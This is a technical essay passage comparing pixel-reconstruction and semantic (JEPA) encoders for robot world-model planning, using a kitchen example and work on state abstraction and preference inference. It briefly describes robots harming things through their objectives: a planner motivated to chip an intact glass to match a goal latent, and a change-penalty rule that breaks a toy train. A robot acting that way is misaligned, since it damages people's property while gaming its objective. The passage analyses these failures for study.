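An encoder trained to reconstruct pixels avoids the risk of dropping visible detail, which is a reason to use one for planning. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared three such encoders with three that produce what they call semantic latents. They trained the same type of predictor on the same recordings of a robot arm and changed only the encoder and the parts that connect to it. The reconstruction encoders were a standard variational autoencoder (VAE), a variant called VA-VAE, and the one from Cosmos. The semantic encoders were V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2.

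In one test, a planner had to find the actions that led from one recorded image to another. In a second test, an existing robot-control model acted inside the predicted video, and two vision-language models judged whether the robot-control model had completed its task. The table gives results for the smaller predictor.

| Encoder | Error in recovered actions, four steps | Success in predicted video |
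|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.612 | 16.9% |
| VA-VAE | 0.543 | 17.5% |
| Cosmos | 0.661 | 24.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.424 | 34.4% |
| Web-DINO | 0.474 | 21.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.523 | 32.5% |

V-JEPA 2.1 had the best result in both columns. For single steps, SigLIP 2 recovered the actions slightly more accurately (0.082 against 0.084).

The VAE did best on picture quality, mainly with a larger predictor. With that predictor, it had the most realistic images and video by two standard measures and the smallest depth error. The larger predictor also narrowed the gap in task success, but the VAE and Cosmos still did worse than all the semantic encoders at recovering single-step actions.

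The errors also differed between the two groups. With the VAE and Cosmos, the predicted video could look convincing but get a basket or a towel wrong, while with V-JEPA 2.1 it showed the right task but the drawer did not open far enough. Semantic latents thus have a weakness in geometry and contact, which matter for many goals.

This comparison is fairer than the one between V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos, because the predictor and the robot data are the same. But the encoders differ in size and training data, so the results don't isolate the effect of predicting latents. They do show that keeping more image detail doesn't by itself make a latent better for planning.

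### Sorting the failures

Three questions distinguish most of these failures. Can a good probe read the detail from the latent? If so, does changing only that detail noticeably change the distance? Does the distance decrease along the route the agent has to take?

| Failure | Clear example | Evidence | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail absent | Part of the gripper's rotation in the cube task, with LeWorldModel | Linear and nonlinear probes did worse than guessing the average | True states during encoder training |
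| Detail present but underweighted | The object's position in Meta-World | A linear probe found the object, but the hand dominated the distance | A nearby target from a recording |
| Distance ignores reachability | A ball across the wall from its goal in DotWall | The distance was low where the remaining route was long | A distance learned from successful attempts |

The gripper example comes from Hu and colleagues' probes. With SCALE's extra loss, a linear probe explained 99 percent of the variance in the same quantity. Changing the distance could not have achieved this, because there would have been nothing to amplify.

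Some failures fit none of these rows. The averaged future in the two-door test comes from the predictor, and it would remain even if the encoder kept every detail and the distance weighted them all correctly. Another failure has not yet been explained. Hara and Suzuki applied their loss for the hand's position to a predictor on top of a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. The error in reading the hand's position from the predicted latent halved, from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but success at stacking fell from 29.5 to 24.4 percent. They suspected the distance and tried two corrections, one that equalised the influence of all the latent's numbers and one that gave the hand's position more weight. Neither restored the original success rate.

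## Whether unpredictable detail is irrelevant to what people want

A better distance helps only if the latent still contains what the person cares about. JEPA training does little to preserve details that the context doesn't determine and that don't help predict anything else. Losing them would be harmless if nobody ever cared about them. LeCun's lecture slide puts "irrelevant" and "unpredictable" side by side as if nobody did, and there is a good case for doing that.

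### Why the two might coincide

Most unpredictable variation in a photograph is texture and noise. If camera noise randomises the last bit of every colour value in a 256 by 256 pixel frame, the noise alone amounts to 196,608 bits. Suppose the photographer cares about three yes-or-no facts that the rest of the scene doesn't reveal. If an encoder drops everything unpredictable, fewer than two in every 100,000 of the bits it drops matter to the photographer.

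Planning gives another reason. Suppose one cost, $c_1$, depends on the part of the scene $r_a$ that action $a$ produces, and another, $c_2$, depends on an unpredictable detail $d$ that no action affects. The expected total is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[c_1(r_a)\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[c_2(d)\bigr].$$

The second term is the same for every action, so it can't change which action is best. For example, you may care a lot whether it rains tomorrow, but that gives you no reason to set the table differently tonight.

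A photograph of a goal also records details the photographer didn't intend as part of it, such as afternoon shadows, the angle of a spoon and a few crumbs. To reproduce them all, a robot would have to arrange the crumbs and wait for the same sunlight. Hu and colleagues suspected a problem of this kind when S-JEPA worked better with typed instructions than with goal images. An encoder that ignores such details represents the intended goal more closely.

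### Where the reasoning breaks down

The counting argument weights every bit equally. An encoder can be right to leave out more than 99.99 percent of the unpredictable bits and still be wrong to leave out the one that shows which medicine is in a pack.

The planning argument is valid only for the future values of details that no action affects, and only if costs are additive. Each condition often fails.

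A detail can be visible now even if its future is unpredictable. You can't predict the next colour of a random traffic light, but you can see its present colour, which determines whether you should cross. The bit in Pendharkar's experiments was of this kind, and the JEPAs trained without rewards lost it.

The harm from an unpredictable event can also depend on what the planner does. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a cat will jump onto the table this afternoon, a glass is safer in the middle of the table than at the edge. To take this into account, the planner must represent that a jump is possible, but it doesn't need to predict whether one will happen, which nobody can foresee.

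Finally, a robot may control an event that an onlooker cannot predict. When someone in a web video puts down a pack of pills, it may land with either side up, which is 1 bit of uncertainty if both are equally likely. For a robot that is holding the pack and can see which side is up, the uncertainty is close to zero, because the turn of its wrist determines how the pack lands. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from video without any record of actions, so the side that landed up was effectively a matter of chance in its training.

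Many of the details people want are also likely to be unpredictable, because nobody needs a photograph to specify an arrangement that the rest of the scene and ordinary habits already settle. Suppose nine households in ten put a mug on its coaster. A photograph that shows this gives a helper who knows the habit only 0.15 bits of information. If half of all households keep their pills with the label up, a photograph that shows the label gives 1 bit. A goal image is therefore most useful to such a helper where the context is least informative. But a detail can take many bits to describe and still be irrelevant, like the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

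### One photograph, five details

Suppose Anna photographs her kitchen table the way she wants a robot to leave it every evening. Her mug is on a coaster, a pack of pills lies label up, and next to them is a glass with a chipped rim. The photograph also shows leaves outside the window and a poster on the wall.

We can judge what is predictable by imagining a model trained on a lot of household video. Its input is a view of the same kitchen in the morning, with the mug, pills and glasses still on the worktop. It has to predict the evening photograph with no information about what anyone will do in between.

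Nobody has run this trial with a robot. The last column of the table is an inference from the robot and simulator results above.

| Detail | Does the context predict it? | Can the arm change it? | Does Anna care? | What V-JEPA 2's planner would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on its coaster | Mostly, because people with coasters tend to use them | Yes | Yes, because mugs leave rings on the wood | Carry the mug to the coaster, perhaps leaving it over the edge |
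| Pill pack with label up | No, because either side can be up | Yes, by turning the pack over | Yes, because she reads the name before taking a pill | Put the pack in the right place without turning it over |
| Chipped glass | No, because any glass might be on the table | Only by fetching a different glass | It depends on why the glass is there | Fetch whichever glass is easiest to reach |
| Leaves outside the window | No | No | No | Choose the same movements whatever the leaves look like |
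| Fixed poster | Yes, because it is already on the wall | No | No | Choose the same movements, but keep the arm from covering it |

The mug is predictable and relevant. V-JEPA 2's planner usually placed a cup correctly when given photographs of the intermediate steps, so it would probably place the mug with similar help. The main worry is precision, because the gripper ended within 4 cm of its target in the reaching tests, and a mug 4 cm off centre would hang over the edge of most coasters.

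Which side of the pill pack faces up is unpredictable and relevant to the request. The encoder probably records this when the pack is clearly visible, because the printed and plain sides look different. But turning the pack over starts with lifting it, which makes the scene look less like the photograph, so a planner that plans only one movement ahead would leave the pack as it is. Planning further ahead would help only if the predictor had learned how turning a pack over changes the scene. On days when the pack happened to start label up, the robot would appear to understand the request.

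The leaves are unpredictable and irrelevant, so an encoder that drops them does no harm. Keeping them would do little harm to the planner either, because the arm can't move them. Ignoring them helps mostly during training, when they would otherwise add error or take up space in the latent.

The poster is predictable and irrelevant, so it would take up space in the latent without helping Anna, as the fixed backgrounds did in the synthetic experiments. With V-JEPA 2's own masks, the table would list the poster as unpredictable, because a mask that hides the whole poster throughout a clip makes its design impossible to guess.

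Predictability therefore correctly indicates relevance for the mug and the leaves, but not for the pills and the poster. Losing the label on the pills is the worse error, because no planner can recover information that the encoder has dropped, while a latent that keeps the poster may still represent everything else.

Perhaps Anna took the chipped glass because it was the first one in the cupboard, and she would be happier with an intact one. Or perhaps she keeps it for watering her herbs, and replacing it with an intact one would be a mistake. The photograph and the goal latent are the same in both cases.

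If the encoder represents the chip, the planner slightly favors the chipped glass, which suits only the Anna with the herbs. For the other Anna, the planner has an odd incentive to damage an intact glass. An intact glass in the right place would be slightly further from the goal latent than a chipped one, so knocking a piece out of the rim would lower the planning energy.

### Relevance needs a task

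Research on state abstraction makes this point precise using Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard way to describe a task. An MDP lists the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. An abstraction groups states that a decision-maker does not need to distinguish.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five kinds of abstraction from their 2006 theory. They differ in what the grouping has to preserve:

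1. the reward and the next-state probabilities for every action
2. the long-run value of every action under every way of behaving
3. the long-run value of every action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards
4. the best action and its value
5. the best action alone

Planning on the grouped states still finds the best behaviour with any of the first four groupings. It can fail with the fifth, even though that grouping only combines states that share a best action.

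A feature is irrelevant to an abstraction if ignoring it never merges two states that the abstraction keeps apart. (The paper's printed definition reverses this condition, but its example makes the meaning clear.) In the example, an agent moves through a grid, and each state also has a colour and a counter. One extra action advances the colour by one, and another advances the counter by one. Advancing the counter always costs 1, but advancing the colour costs more the higher its current value.

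The abstraction drops the counter but has to keep the colour and both coordinates of the agent's position to preserve the value of every action under optimal behaviour. If it only has to preserve the best action and its value, it can drop the colour as well.

The colour and the counter advance by the same rule, so they are equally predictable. Only the rewards distinguish them. Training a model purely to predict the next state would provide no basis for keeping one and dropping the other.

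All five definitions depend on rewards, either directly or through the values and best actions that rewards determine. V-JEPA 2's training used no rewards, so its encoder would be the same if Anna stopped caring about her pill label, as in Drexel and colleagues' proof about CT scans.

Designers who don't know the future task can be cautious about discarding features. Walsh and colleagues sample several tasks and keep every feature that at least one of them needs. They warn that the selection may be inadequate if the sample is small or the new task is rare.

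Suppose one household task in a hundred depends on which way up a label is. A random sample of 20 tasks would have an 82 percent chance of including no such task, and getting that chance below 5 percent would take about 300 tasks. As the range of possible tasks grows, the features to keep come closer to including everything visible, which is what pixel reconstruction is meant to retain.

A defender of JEPAs could answer that training a model to fill in missing parts of millions of videos is a rough substitute for sampling tasks, because much of what people do depends on where things are and how they move. That is probably true for the mug, but it would be true for the pill pack only if the videos showed people doing something different when the label faces down.

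### What people want left alone

Anna also cares about things she wouldn't think to photograph. Suppose a vase stands on the floor between the worktop and the table, just outside the picture. She wants it intact, but the goal image gives the robot no reason to avoid it.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that people forget to mention such preferences because their homes already satisfy them. In its main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Alice has been living in the room, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now.

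Their algorithm turns this into a calculation. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, with weights $\theta$. It then looks for the weights that make the observed scene $s_0$ most likely, adding up every history that could have led to it:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in }s_0}p(\text{history}\mid\theta).$$

Suppose that someone who doesn't care about the vase has an even chance of breaking it each month, while someone who cares never breaks it, and that both kinds of people are equally common. If the vase is intact after one month, there is a 67 percent chance that Alice cares about it. After five months, the chance is 97 percent. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in their small simulated worlds. When the algorithm assumed that Alice had been acting for longer, it still correctly inferred what the robot shouldn't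 do, but it got worse at inferring which tasks she wanted done.

They compared this with a simpler rule that penalizes the robot for any change to the scene's features. That rule also protects the vase. But in a room with a toy train running on a track, the robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train stops moving. The algorithm that infers preferences gave the train's position no weight, because no preference about it helped to explain the scene, so the robot left the train alone.

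The penalty in the simpler rule is the distance between the current features and those of the starting scene. V-JEPA 2's planning energy has the same form, with the goal image in place of the starting scene. This gives some protection, because breaking a glass that is intact in the goal image raises the energy if the encoder records the damage. It also carries the same risk as the simpler rule, because if Anna's photograph shows a toy train halfway round its track, the arm can make the scene match the photograph by stopping the train there.

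Predictability is also a poor guide to what people want. A train on a fixed track is easy to forecast, so a predictive encoder would tend to keep its position, whether or not people care about it. Damage to objects is usually small, rare and hard to foresee, so the encoder may lose it. Even if the encoder records every chip in an object, a predictor trained with an L1 loss can omit the risk of a chip from its forecasts.

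Suppose a quick movement lowers the energy by 0.2 units but has a one-in-ten chance of chipping Anna's mug, and that a chip is as bad for her as a 10-unit increase in energy. The expected harm is 1 unit, five times the gain. But the median outcome is an intact mug, so the forecast contains no chip and the planner chooses the quick movement.

Inferring preferences from the scene also has limits. If Alice's route never went near the vase, the fact that it is intact is no evidence that she cares about it. In that test the robot walked over the vase, whereas the simpler rule protected it. When the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting point, its inference also included routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

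Shah and colleagues also wrote the list of features by hand and gave the algorithm an exact model of how the world works. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), simulates backwards from the observed scene to find possible histories. It concludes that the state of the environment can greatly reduce the need for human supervision but can't completely replace rewards.

Combining this approach with a JEPA encoder would not recover a detail that the encoder drops. If the encoder is invariant to chips, a home where every glass is intact produces the same latents as one where half are chipped. No algorithm could then infer from the latents whether the owner minds chipped glasses.

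### The objection to purely latent training

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, understand why designers want to avoid predicting irrelevant detail, but doubt that the right way is to remove the decoder, the network that turns a latent back into an image. They argue that without a decoder, nothing ties the predicted latents directly to observable data, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned how the world works or has found a trivial solution such as collapse.

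They also compare two ways of scoring a prediction. Let $\hat s$ be the predicted latent, $o'$ the image that really follows, $h$ the encoder and $g$ the decoder. A latent loss compares $\hat s$ with the latent of the real image, while a generative loss decodes $\hat s$ and compares the two images. Their theorem relates them:

$$\lVert \hat s-h(o')\rVert\;\le\;\lVert g(\hat s)-o'\rVert+\epsilon .$$

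Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error from decoding a latent and re-encoding the result. Xing and colleagues expect it to be small in practice. If it is, a prediction that scores well on images must also score well on latents. The reverse need not hold, so a latent loss can miss mistakes that an image loss would penalise.

The theorem also requires that the encoder not stretch distances. If $h$ multiplies every pixel value by ten and $g$ divides by ten, $\epsilon$ is zero but the latent loss is ten times the generative one. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on the theorem. Suppose the robot turns over a pack, and the model predicts a label for headache pills but the real label names a heart drug. If the encoder gives both labels the same latent, the latent loss is zero, but the generative loss isn't, because the decoded image can't match both labels.

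This shows that latent training can ignore errors, but not that those errors matter. The designers intended it to ignore the leaves. A generative loss doesn't measure importance either. If the leaves fill thirty patches and the label fills one, errors in the leaves can add thirty times as much to the loss. In a comparison of six encoders by Nilaksh and colleagues, the three trained to reconstruct images were the worst at recovering a robot's actions over four steps.

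The problem is older than JEPAs. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes it as objective mismatch, in which a model's prediction or reconstruction loss is often uncorrelated with how well the model works for control. The paper criticizes the current practice of ranking world models by how realistic their videos look as the same mistake.

Xing and colleagues want models to learn from pixels but not to plan in them. They propose a rival architecture with several levels. The lowest predicts latents for fine sensory detail and has a decoder, so training can compare its predictions with real observations. Higher levels use discrete symbols and language for longer plans.

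The follow-up, *PAN* (2025), presents a system built on this idea. It answers LeCun's objection that reconstruction is intractable and wasteful by arguing that a suitable architecture keeps the computation manageable. It also separates the world model, which learns from prediction errors, from the agent, which learns from rewards, so PAN's world model doesn't learn what people want either. But it would be more likely than a JEPA to have the label available when the agent needs it.

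### What defenders of latent prediction can reply

One reply, which LeCun suggests, is to train extra outputs on variables already known to matter. In Pendharkar's small worlds, reward labels on a small share of the data were enough. For Anna's kitchen, a designer could label a few thousand pictures of packs by which side is up.

If the detail is already in the latent, changing the planner's objective may be enough, as it was in Singh's two-room tests. At least in those runs, Singh also found that choosing a model by its prediction loss favoured models whose latent distances were worse for planning. Designers can check those distances without running a planner. But all these remedies only work if somebody has thought of the detail, so an objective that accounts for pill labels won't protect the glass that Anna uses for her herbs.

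Another possible answer is a hierarchy of predictive models. Assran and colleagues say that longer tasks without intermediate photographs will need further advances, and suggest models that predict at several scales of space and time and at different levels of abstraction. A detail that is unpredictable over an hour can be predictable over a quarter of a second. Nobody can predict in the morning which way up a pack of pills will be in the evening, but a pack that is lying label up now will almost certainly be label up in the next frame. A fast lower level could therefore represent the label even if a slow upper level leaves it out.

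This helps only if the goal passed to the lower level still includes the label, and an intermediate goal predicted by the upper level may omit it. For the last few movements, the planner could aim at the latent of Anna's own photograph instead. Xing and colleagues also favour a hierarchy, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the bottom level should learn by reconstructing what it observes.

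Assran and colleagues also want their planner to accept goals in words, which they think may suit some situations better than images. "Put the pills by the mug with the label up" mentions the details that matter and omits the leaves, the poster and the shadows. If Anna wrote that any glass would do, that would also settle the case of the chipped glass.

An instruction in words must also be converted into a goal latent. If the encoder gives a pack the same latent whichever side is up, no latent can represent "label up", however clear the instruction is. People also omit the same things from instructions as from photographs. Alice's request to go to the purple door was a good instruction, but it didn't mention the vase.

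Shah and colleagues suggest that when an instruction conflicts with what a robot has inferred from the scene, the robot could tell the person and ask for more information. For the chipped glass, one question to Anna would be enough. But the robot can ask about the chip only if its latent encodes it.
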